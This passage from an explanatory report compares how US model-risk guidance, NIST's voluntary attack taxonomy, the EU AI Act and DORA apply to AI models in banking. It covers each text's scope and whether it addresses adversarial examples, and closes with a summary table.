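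The new guidance is advisory. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the supervisor of national banks, states that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. Supervisors can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance covers only some of the systems discussed above. A trained fraud classifier counts as a model, but hand-written blocking rules generally do not. FinBERT appears to be covered because it only assigns labels, while FinGPT and trading agents are not, because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies said in April 2026 that they planned to request information about banks' use of such systems.

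NIST's taxonomy of attacks is voluntary. It gives banks and vendors common terms for what an attacker knows and wants, which are useful when they write a test plan or a contract, but following it doesn't certify that a model is robust.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Scope in finance | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Systems that assess people's creditworthiness | Named |
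| DORA | Binding since January 2025 | Information systems of EU financial firms | No specific rule |
| US model-risk guidance | Advice | Mainly large banks; excludes generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Any organisation | Main subject |
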